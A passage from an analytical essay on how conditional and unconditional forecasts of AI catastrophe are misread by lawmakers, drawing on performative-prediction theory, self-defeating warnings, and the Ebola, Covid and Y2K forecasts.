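The change of date matters because, if the danger were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% risk by September 2036 would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the danger comes early, but he didn't say so.

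The missing policy assumption matters most for Khanna's argument. After citing the figure, Khanna made five demands, including a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, certification before release, and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. If Hubinger's figure already allows for some chance that Congress passes such measures, the risk without them is higher than 10% and Khanna understated the case. If the figure assumes the current path, Khanna used it correctly, but it doesn't show how much the five measures would reduce the risk.

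### The response in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days, Solender reported. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill, written with his Republican co-sponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran, that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" under human control. Moran wanted "prudent policymaking" that lets AI flourish. Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee.

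Some Republicans were also alarmed. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). President Trump said he was not concerned. The House had four session days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections, and its leaders planned to spend some of that time on a data center bill.

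These proposals differ greatly in cost and strength, and the 10% figure doesn't help in choosing between them. A kill switch might remove a tenth of the risk or most of it. None of the lawmakers whom Solender and Reuters quoted asked what Hubinger had assumed or how much any of the bills would lower the estimate.

At least one Democrat felt no pressure to act. The senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and said that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee, partly so that their own staff wouldn't have to spend time learning about AI. Advisers who present conditional estimates may get a similar reaction, because an estimate that assumes no response is normally their highest number and so the most likely to sound extreme.

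However, Coxon's post included no probability or condition, and the lawmaker may have disagreed with him about the technology, so this is not a clear case of confusing the two kinds of estimate.

The evidence that officials misread these estimates is anecdotal and doesn't show how common any of the mistakes is. Khanna's post shows a lawmaker altering a warning while repeating it. The reports from September 2026 describe dismissals and delays consistent with the other two mistakes, but no official in them explained a decision by citing a low forecast or by treating a conditional estimate as a prediction.

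Axios suggested a different reason for the confusion, that researchers use percentages to convey deep uncertainty while the public hears a safety alarm. It compared Hubinger's warning to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger deciding whether to board wants to know the overall risk, because the passenger can't change it. Congress is in the position of a regulator deciding whether to let the aircraft fly, who also needs to know how a redesign would change the risk.

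### What public figures state and leave out

Hubinger's omission is common. Other prominent warnings also leave out the event, the date or the assumed response, or they concern something other than a catastrophe.

| Speaker | Figure and event | Period | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10%: AI kills all humans | A decade | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%: AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | Not stated |
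| Dario Amodei | 25%: things go "really, really badly" | Not reported | Not reported |
| Alex Turner | About 1 in 3: AI takeover | Not reported | Not reported |
| Jacob Coxon | Over 50%: humans lose control of AI | Not stated | "On the current path" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 50%: companies automate AI research | By end of 2028 | Not stated |
| Paul Christiano | 1 in 3: AI able to overthrow the government | One year | No slowing down |

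*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton's figure as the one he would give if he were advising governments. It also quotes him saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50%." He explained then that the lower number allows for the views of people he knows who are less worried, so the gap does not come from a difference in conditions, though it looks like one. In September 2026, according to Semafor, he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate." He was responding to Hubinger's warning, which covered ten years, so he has now attached about the same number to two different periods.

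Axios reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly", which could cover far more than extinction. Scribner gives his range as 10% to 25%, and also lists Elon Musk at around 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. None of these estimates comes with an assumption about governments. The omission hardly matters for Yampolskiy's, because rearranging the formula for the ceiling shows that a forecast that high leaves almost no chance that any response would work.

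Witnesses at public hearings did somewhat better. On October 5, 2026, Coxon told the New York City Council that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction." Coxon gave a current-policy estimate for loss of control but no separate figure for extinction. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, quoted the sentence in full, but the headline and the article's opening sentence both left out "on the current path." Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who testified under subpoena, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three," but Gioino reports no date or condition for this estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell the council how big the risk was. The council was considering a package of AI bills, so estimates of the risk with and without those bills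 would have been most useful, but no witness is reported to have given them.

Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, avoided giving a probability of catastrophe to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028, and called handing AI development to AI "a recipe for disaster." He then recommended that companies cut the share of their computing power spent on AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. That would delay automation, so his 50% estimate also depends on policy. A senator could reasonably have asked whether that estimate already included the chance that Congress would take his advice.

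Christiano's warnings have the clearest conditions. In September 2026 he wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment," he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, says the estimate applies to the current trajectory, "absent any slowing down." The episode's title describes such AI as possibly 12 months away and omits this condition. The estimate is about what AI will be able to do, but a reader could easily mistake it for a 1 in 3 chance that AI will overthrow the government.

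### Survey questions that leave the response open

In the best-known surveys of AI researchers, respondents all answer the same question but aren't told what to assume about governments. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes the latest to appear, for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers in 2024. More than half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. Alexander reasonably uses the result to show that researchers without ties to AI companies are worried too, but it can't show how worried they would be if nobody acted.

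In an earlier round of the survey, run in 2023, Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing" that outcome. Another version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it, and a third added "within the next 100 years." None of the versions mentions laws, treaties or safety efforts. The most natural reading is that they ask for an all-things-considered forecast, but some respondents may have imagined AI development continuing without interference, and the answers can't be used to tell which ones did.

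The median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about losing control. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but a change of wording that should have lowered the median doubled it. Ord's two figures also differ by a factor of two, so even a survey that specified the response could give a rather noisy measure of its effect.

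Another question in the same survey asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say how good or bad the long-run result would be. The condition concerns technology, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios for slow and rapid progress, and again leaves the response open.

The 272 experts in the study by MIT and the University of Queensland estimated the risks both under business as usual and with efforts to reduce them. The chart accompanying Scribner's September 2026 explanation of AI doom for a wide audience showed only the business-as-usual estimates, from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. It was labeled "under the current business path," but without the second set of estimates, readers couldn't see how much the experts thought efforts to reduce the risks would help. The chart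 also appeared under a heading about how AI would kill everyone, although its percentages were for catastrophic harm by 2030, a much broader category.

### The reasonable worst case

The way government planners describe risks adds to the confusion. The UK government's National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious dangers to the country, describes each one through a "reasonable worst-case scenario." This is the worst version of the event that planners consider plausible, after setting aside highly unlikely variations. They rate the likelihood of each scenario separately and state that the scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

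In the 2023 edition, the pandemic scenario has half the population falling ill and about 840,000 people dying. The scenario describes an "unmitigated" outbreak, so 840,000 is the number of deaths planners would expect from a severe disease if nobody did anything to slow it. Reading that number as a forecast would repeat the mistake of the committee that took A's 20% as a prediction. In 2009, newspapers treated the government's worst case for swine flu as something close to a forecast.

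An official who works with such scenarios may make the opposite mistake with AI. The official may hear that the risk is 20% if governments do nothing, and assume that 20% is the top of the plausible range and the real figure is much lower. But 20% is A's best guess for a world without a response. A might think the evidence supports anything from 10% to 40% for that world, and a true worst case would start from 40%. The official might even discount A's 11% forecast in the same way. That forecast already allows for a probable response, so the official would be counting the effect of the response twice.

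Worst-case scenarios are useful for deciding how much to prepare. A health ministry can use the figure of 840,000 deaths to work out how many hospital beds and how much protective equipment it might need, but not to decide whether to close schools.

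## Warnings that change the outcome they predict

An estimate can change the risk it describes if officials act on it, whether or not they read it correctly. For example, if an adviser publishes a high probability of catastrophe and a government responds with an effective law, the probability falls and the published figure becomes too high.

In a 1936 paper on the unintended consequences of deliberate action, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, and workers responded by organizing and bargaining collectively, which slowed the decline Marx had expected.

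Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, concentrated on the opposite effect, in which a false belief leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He imagined a healthy bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a false rumor that it is insolvent and ruin it by withdrawing their money. In a footnote, he called the counterpart a "suicidal prophecy," which changes behavior so much that it fails to come true. A *self-defeating warning* is a suicidal prophecy about harm.

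Merton thought both effects were unique to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. They are common in daily life. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and its traffic gets worse.

### What happens when adviser A publishes a number

Adviser A's 11% forecast combined a 20% risk without a government response, a 5% risk with one and a 60% chance of a response. Suppose instead that the government's chance of responding is four times the probability A publishes, up to 100%.

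If A publishes 20%, the government has an 80% chance of acting, which lowers the risk by 12 points (80% of 15), to 8%. If A then corrects the published figure to 8%, the government has only a 32% chance of acting, so the risk becomes 15.2%.

| Figure A publishes | Chance the government acts | Risk after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 8% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 11% | 44% | 13.4% |
| 8% | 32% | 15.2% |

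Only 12.5% stays true once A has published it, which makes it the *self-consistent forecast*. A can find it by setting the published figure equal to the risk that follows from it:

published figure = 20% − (4 × published figure × 15 points)

The right-hand side simplifies to 20% minus 0.6 times the published figure, so 1.6 times the figure must equal 20%.

A government might instead act only if the published figure is 10% or more. Publishing 10% or more would then lead to action and a risk of 5%, and publishing a lower figure would lead to inaction and a risk of 20%, so no single published figure can match the resulting risk. The estimate "20% without a response, 5% with one" is true whatever the government decides, because neither number depends on the decision.

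### When a self-consistent forecast exists

Economists debated this problem long before anyone estimated AI risk. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle because any forecast with enough authority would change the economic activity it described.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones. Using prices as their example, they asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election polls, which may draw some voters to the leader and others to the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, meaning that a tiny change in the published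 figure never makes the outcome jump.

In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain Simon's argument with a drawing. It is a square with the published forecast along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the resulting risk up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch this diagonal, and the point where it does is a self-consistent forecast. For the government that responds gradually, the line slopes down from 20% and crosses the diagonal at 12.5%. For the government with a 10% threshold, the line stays at 20% up to the threshold, then jumps down to 5% without touching the diagonal.

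The practical importance of the threshold is debatable. A reader commenting on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* calls such cases pathological, like a friend who tries to prove your guess about their half-marathon time wrong. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that cutoffs are common. For example, school counselors give extra help to students whose predicted results fall below a fixed score.

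An adviser who doesn't know the exact cutoff can still make a self-consistent forecast. If A thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 8% and 12%, then publishing a figure of about 10.5% gives a 63% chance of action and a risk of about 10.5%. The government's rule still has a sharp cutoff, but the probability A assigns to action rises smoothly with the published figure.

It is harder to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that a forecaster needs to know the whole chain of reactions, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each level of belief has its own correct prediction. If the government's chance of acting were only twice the published figure, A's self-consistent forecast would be 15.4%. If A still published 12.5%, the risk would be about 16%. Few advisers could tell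 whether the right multiplier is two or four. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a richer model, of markets under uncertainty, a correct prediction may not exist even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

Computer scientists have since studied whether forecasters can find such a figure by trial and error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field of the same name, examines predictive models that influence what they predict. For example, a bank may charge a borrower a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, and the high rate makes default more likely. The bank then retrains the model on the new data, which changes its lending again. The paper proves that repeated retraining settles if people respond mildly enough to the predictions,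 and that it may otherwise never settle.

With the multiplier of four, A would publish 20%, then correct it to 8%, 15.2%, 10.9% and 13.5%. Each error would be 60% as large as the one before, so the forecasts would approach 12.5%. With a multiplier of eight, the self-consistent forecast is 9.1%, but A's corrections would end up alternating between 5% and 14% forever. An adviser on AI catastrophe cannot correct a forecast this way, because nobody can observe the true risk after each announcement.

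A forecaster can get around the threshold by choosing between figures at random. Perdomo proved that this can always make the forecaster right on average, however abruptly people respond. For the government with the 10% rule, A could publish 10% with a probability of two thirds and a figure just below 10% otherwise. The average risk would then be two thirds of 5% plus one third of 20%, which is 10%. But this would be a terrible way to advise a government, because chance would decide whether it acted, and the risk after each announcement would still be 5 or 10 points away from the published figure.

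Perdomo also warns that a forecast can match the outcome on average and still be poor. In his example, forecasts of about 50% keep an event close to a coin flip, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would make the result 99% predictable.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. A comment under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster can improve its score by forecasting more accurately or by making the outcome easier to predict. One common method penalizes the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 100% if the event happens and 0% if it doesn't. With the gradual government, A would get the best expected score by publishing about 23%. The government would then be 91% likely to act, and the real risk would be about 6%. The forecast would be more than three times the real risk, but it would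 score well because the catastrophe had become unlikely.

### Sleepwalk bias

Many forecasters never try to work out how people will react to a predicted disaster, and the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that they tend to underestimate that reaction. He called this *sleepwalk bias*, the assumption that people will walk into disaster without reacting. His examples are Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and resource shortages, and the Y2K bug, which people expected to crash computers at the start of 2000. He thought that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it. One cause, in his view, is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it.

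Commenters offered counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to resolve the crisis before the First World War and failed. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, but its owners had provided too few lifeboats and the crew did not fill the ones they had. In 2008 traders assumed that the monetary authorities had brought the business cycle under control. Schubert replied that he had never claimed that societies always respond, only that they fail less often than people expect.

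Settling that question would require a representative sample of predictions and their outcomes, rather than a list of disasters. One commenter thought such a sample would be hard to collect. Even well-known cases are disputed. Thomas Malthus is famous for wrongly predicting that the world would run out of food, but a commenter pointed out that his prediction was conditional on population growing without limit.

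Schubert later listed circumstances in which people are more likely to sleepwalk:

- the disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react;
- people can't tell whether it will happen, or can't easily observe it;
- it is visible but less pressing than voters' other concerns;
- conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost;
- the problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought.

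He gave artificial general intelligence as a possible example of a danger that people can't easily observe, and several of the other circumstances may also apply to AI. An AI company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. During the warnings of September 2026, the companies were pleading for somebody else to slow the race, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Engineers facing the Y2K bug, by contrast, knew when the danger would come and how to fix the bug. So even if people usually overestimate sleepwalking, they may not be overestimating it for AI.

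Schubert next distinguished predictions, which are roughly all-things-considered forecasts, from warnings, which are roughly no-response estimates. He thought that a warning of the form "if nothing is done, there will be a disaster" has little effect because listeners know that somebody will do something, and that an unconditional prediction of disaster affects them more. Forecasters who want action are therefore tempted to predict instead of warn, and many switch between the two without noticing. Schubert thought this makes many of their statements look too pessimistic when read as pure predictions.

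Schubert's account of how people talk seems plausible, but the listeners he describes are making a mistake. An official who thinks "somebody will do something" may be the person who needs to act, and if every official reasons this way, nobody will. An unconditional prediction shouldn't move a careful official either, because it already includes a guess about what the official will do. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of soccer player Mohamed Salah, who doesn't stop trying to score just because forecasters usually expect Liverpool to win. Schubert didn't test which wording moves officials more, so his claim that predictions work better than warnings remains a guess about psychology.

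He concluded that people who worry about existential risk may be somewhat too pessimistic, though he said other considerations could outweigh this one. He also warned against relaxing, because optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too. If A publishes an estimate of 8% to the gradual government, the risk nearly doubles to 15.2%.

### Conditional predictions as a remedy

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes that forecasters publish conditional predictions rather than unconditional ones. Climate scientists, for example, often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. The post suggests this is because they fear that a forecast allowing for society's response would weaken the concern that drives it. With conditional predictions, they could accurately describe both what happens if nobody acts and what happens if governments do.

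The proposal works well for adviser A, who does not need to know whether the government responds gradually or at a threshold, or how far it believes advisers. The pair of estimates also shows how much risk the policy removes, which neither a self-consistent forecast nor the 11% headlines can show. Adviser B's self-consistent forecast for the government that responds gradually would be 11.1%, close to A's 12.5%.

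But conditional predictions can still defeat themselves, contrary to the post's claim, unless the condition covers everything that publication changes. A's 20% doesn't specify what companies will do. If the warning prompts companies to test their models for longer, the risk without government action might fall to 16%, and A's published 20% would be too high. A could add a condition about companies, but the estimate would then apply to a narrower, less likely scenario and be less useful to a legislature that can't control how companies react.

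The with-policy estimate can also change. An alarmed government might enforce a law more strictly than A had assumed, bringing the remaining risk below 5%. These errors will often be smaller than those in a headline forecast, because the condition specifies the government's decision, which is the reaction that matters most to the government.

### Prophecies made so that they will not come true

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology had made it possible for people to end human life. When forecasts about such a technology conflict, he thought, people should give the gloomy forecast more weight than the hopeful one, because nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. He saw a prophecy of doom as an attempt to prevent the doom, so it may have worked if it doesn't come true.

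Jonas's rule is about how much weight decision-makers should give a terrible possibility. It does not require anyone to exaggerate, since an official could follow it by acting on an honest forecast of 5%.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on Jonas in a 2002 book arguing for what he called enlightened doomsaying. He thought the main obstacle to preventing catastrophes is that people may know a disaster is coming and still not believe it. His remedy was to treat the catastrophe as fated, so that people take it seriously enough to act. But if a prophet convinces everyone, people may prevent the disaster, and then it was never fated. Dupuy's answer was to describe a future repellent enough that people prevent it and credible enough that they believe it, while allowing that an accident might still bring it about. His model was nuclear deterrence, which in his view restrains nuclear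 powers because destruction always remains possible.

This resembles a self-consistent forecast, since the prophecy must still be true after people react to it. A's 12.5% is high enough to give the gradual government an even chance of acting, and the remaining risk still matches the forecast. However, Dupuy distrusted ordinary risk calculation for such events and did not present his fated future as a probability. A ministry would probably also struggle to use his approach, since its staff would have to treat the disaster as certain while judging how likely each policy is to prevent it.

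Neither philosopher's view settles whether an adviser may overstate a forecast to provoke action. If A publishes the self-consistent 12.5%, the gradual government might well do nothing. If A publishes 25%, which is higher than A's estimate under any assumption, the government is certain to act and the risk falls to 5%. The exaggeration would remove 7.5 percentage points of risk, which is a serious argument for it if A is right about everything else.

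But B could publish 25% just as sincerely, and the government would then adopt B's policy at great expense and lower the risk only from 11.1% to 10%. Officials who see two inflated figures can't tell which adviser has the better policy. If they learn that advisers inflate, they will discount what they hear, and an adviser who really believes 25% will have no way to convey that. Other people also rely on the forecast, including ministries deciding how much to stockpile. As the dispute over RCP8.5 showed, opponents can use a discredited high figure against a whole field.

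A can avoid the dilemma by publishing both the 20% and 5% estimates with their conditions. If Schubert is right that such statements have less effect than an unconditional prediction, this honesty makes action less likely. That drawback is hard to weigh because nobody has measured it.

### Warnings that speed up the race

A warning can also make the danger worse. In Merton's example, two nations each believe war is inevitable. Each builds up arms in response to the other, and the buildup helps cause the war. Some critics think warnings about AI have had a similar effect, because anyone who says AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity is also saying it could become extremely valuable.

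*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) makes the fullest case that warnings about AI risk have added to the risk. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, was a donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of work on AI risk, was another early investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference the Future of Life Institute organized to promote concern about AI, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff left in 2021 to found Anthropic, citing worries about alignment. Landau-Taylor also says that in 2013 he discussed the danger of an arms race with two leaders of the AI safety movement, and that both found it plausible that their campaign would make things worse.

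A 2024 opinion piece in Salon argued that the people warning of doom had done more to speed up AI than those who openly wanted to accelerate it. The forum post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." The post adds that progress in AI also spreads the warnings, since Yudkowsky appeared in *Time* magazine and at TED only after AI had advanced significantly.

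These connections are good evidence that the warnings influenced who built advanced AI and when particular companies began, but weaker evidence that they made advanced AI arrive sooner. Commenters on the forum post doubted that OpenAI was pivotal, since others might have made the same advances, and thought profit now drives the field far more than warnings do. One pointed out that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg came from the same circle as the people issuing the warnings, so he may have shared their ideas from the start.

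Another commenter asked what the alternative to warning people was. If nobody had mentioned the danger, companies would probably have built AI anyway, perhaps a little later and with no one prepared. Playing down AI's abilities to discourage investors would have been a lie that nobody believed. These are good arguments against keeping quiet, but they don't show that all warnings are equally harmless. A warning that dwells on how much power AI will bring may attract more builders than one about how AI systems fail.

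Landau-Taylor expects the same thing to happen with governments. He argues that if officials become convinced AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, they will fund and run it, probably through the military, instead of stopping it. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, thinks this has already begun. He suggests that the warnings helped persuade the White House that AI was critical to the nation's survival. He also thinks they may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, was so aggressive with Anthropic when it resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

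Marcus presents the link to Hegseth only as a possibility, and officials had other reasons to want the technology, including its military uses. Both critics also thought the warnings greatly exaggerated how soon powerful AI would arrive, a criticism that looks much less convincing after the progress of 2026. By September, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. But this progress doesn't refute their point about governments, since a true claim about AI's power could make officials want it just as much as a false one.

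A warning can plausibly make regulation more likely and also speed up the race, so its overall effect on risk depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the gradual government would have had a 10% chance of acting if A had said nothing, which puts the risk at 18.5%. A's announcement of a 12.5% risk raises that chance to 50% and removes 6 points of risk. The announcement still lowers the risk overall if the faster race adds 4 points whether or not the government responds, but A should have said nothing if it adds 8.

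## Judging a warning when the disaster does not happen

Suppose an adviser tells a government that the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is 20% without a new law and 5% with one. The government passes the law, and no catastrophe happens by 2040. The adviser can say that the law worked, while a skeptic who had put the risk at 1% either way can say that it wasted money. Both explanations fit the outcome, because nobody saw what would have happened without the law.

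Reaching 2040 without a catastrophe is slightly better evidence for the skeptic, who gave it a 99% chance, than for A, who gave it a 95% chance with the law in place. An observer who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now give A a 49% chance of being right (95 / (95 + 99)). Going without the law would also have been a poor test. A gave an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe in that case, so a safe outcome would only have lowered A's chance of being right to 45%.

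Emergency planners call a version of this problem the *preparedness paradox*. Good preparation keeps the harm small, which makes the preparation look unnecessary. But bad forecasters can also use the paradox to excuse their mistakes, by crediting the response when a disaster they predicted does not happen. A claim that a warning worked therefore needs evidence just as much as a claim that it was wrong.

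### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015. The whole epidemic, which also hit Guinea and lasted into 2016, had roughly 28,000 reported cases.

*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected 550,000 cases by extending a trend from late August, when cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. The projection assumed no additional interventions and no change in people's behavior, such as fewer unsafe burials. The paper then multiplied the figure by 2.5 because it estimated that most cases went unreported. The 28,000 reported cases are therefore fairly compared with the 550,000, which makes the gap about twentyfold rather than fiftyfold.

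Critics saw even that gap as proof of exaggeration. The CDC replied in its *Questions and Answers* (January 2015) that the earlier figures showed what could happen if nobody slowed the disease, and that treatment units, home care kits, safer burials and changes in behavior had since improved the outlook. Meltzer and colleagues had already stated this condition in September, when they wrote that their higher projections would become "very unlikely" once the planned measures were in place. They had also modeled a response that got 70% of patients into treatment units or safer care at home by late December, and found that it would almost end the epidemic by January 20.

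The blog emptywheel (2015) called the modeling "a remarkable achievement" after the reported total reached 21,000 cases in January. That is too generous, because the scenarios ranged from an epidemic that was almost over to 1.4 million cases. Nearly any outcome would fit that range, unless someone also checked which scenario's assumptions came true.

Some of the gap was probably model error. Meltzer and colleagues had tested the model against only about two weeks of new reports, and its estimates came within 10% of them. They warned that it might be better to project no more than about three months ahead, but the January figure was nearly five months beyond their data. Over that long, small errors in the growth rate compound. Starting from September 30, a doubling time of 15 days instead of 20 makes the January total more than three times as large. The CDC later cut the correction for unreported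 cases from 2.5 to between 1.5 and 2, which would have lowered the headline figure to between 0.8 and 1.1 million. But it chose the new values for conditions in January, so they don't prove that 2.5 was wrong in September.

The response also prevented many cases. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) reports that cases there exceeded the available beds in the fall, and that many areas improved in December as more beds arrived. Several of the same researchers later estimated that the extra beds had prevented about 57,000 cases by early February 2015. In Liberia, cases began to decline before most of the American-built treatment units opened, which suggests that safer burials and people's own caution mattered more there. The CDC's headline projection held such behavior fixed, while the model in *Ebola cases and health system demand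 in Liberia* let hospital admissions and safe burials change over time.

The projection that helped governments most showed the effect of delay. The model projected a peak of 1,335 new cases a day if the scale-up of treatment units began on September 23, and 4,178 if it began a month later. A government could use that comparison even if both numbers were too high.

### Covid in March 2020

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), now widely known as Report 9. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. According to *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based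 Medicine, the projection assumed that each early case would infect 2.4 other people and that 81% of the population would catch the virus.

The report also estimated deaths under several sets of measures:

| What Britain does | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 510,000 |
| The government's earlier plan, mainly isolating suspected cases | 250,000 |
| Isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 94,000 |
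| Isolation of cases, distancing, closed schools and universities | 43,000 |
| All of these measures | 34,000 |

The three lowest figures, from a table by Ferguson and colleagues, are for a scenario in which the government switches measures on and off as intensive care admissions rise and fall. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported the 250,000 figure and described how Prime Minister Boris Johnson shut down social life the day the study came out.

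Nine days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. One writer concluded that he had abandoned the earlier estimate of 510,000. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, pointed out that the new figure assumed continuing restrictions. The earlier estimate assumed no response, so the two did not conflict.

The estimate of 20,000 deaths could be tested against events, and it was too low. The UK had recorded about 40,000 deaths by early June 2020 and more than 160,000 by March 2022, well above both that estimate and the three lowest figures in the table. The comparison is rough because Britain did not follow any of the modeled packages exactly and the model did not include vaccines or new variants. Still, critics called the study alarmist because of a figure that nobody could check, even though its testable figures had been too low.

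Researchers could also test parts of the estimate of 510,000 deaths. It implied that the virus would kill just under 1% of the people it infected, and antibody surveys in England later in 2020 found about 0.9%, so the severity estimate was sound. The weak assumption was that people would carry on as normal while hospitals filled up, which Ferguson and colleagues had themselves called unlikely.

It is harder to say how much of the difference came from government measures. In June 2020, Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* reported an estimate that measures such as lockdowns had saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by early May. But the researchers attributed the whole fall in transmission to government measures, so their model could not identify people who would have stayed home anyway. The economists Austan Goolsbee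 and Chad Syverson tried to separate the effect of legal restrictions from that of voluntary choices by comparing phone data on visits to businesses in neighboring US areas with different rules. Visits fell by about 60% in the spring of 2020, and legal restrictions explained only about 7 percentage points of that fall.

This doesn't show that governments achieved little, because shopping trips are not infections and fear of the virus depended partly on official warnings. It does show that a world without government measures would have been very different from one in which nobody reacted. The estimate of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would react, but Johnson's government needed to know what would happen without government measures.

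### The year 2000 problem

The dispute over the Y2K bug has lasted more than 25 years. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so software might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs worldwide, and on January 1, 2000, very little failed.

Skeptics point out that some countries, including Italy and South Korea, spent far less than the US on Y2K repairs and also had few problems. Many small businesses did nothing and came through fine. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most organizations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Defenders reply that the countries that spent less also relied less on computers, and often ran software that American suppliers had already repaired. They add that testers found real faults in important systems. Some faults were missed, including one in a hospital computer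 in Sheffield, England, that got the ages of pregnant women wrong. More than 150 of them received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome.

Y2K offers better evidence than Ebola or Covid in one respect, because thousands of organizations faced the same deadline with different amounts of preparation. But the organizations that prepared least may have been the ones least at risk, so comparing them doesn't settle whether the warnings were justified. The most useful evidence is probably the repair teams' records, which list the faults they found and what each would have caused. Such records would matter even more for an AI catastrophe that affected everyone at once, because there would be no unprepared countries to compare.

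### How budget forecasters divide up their errors

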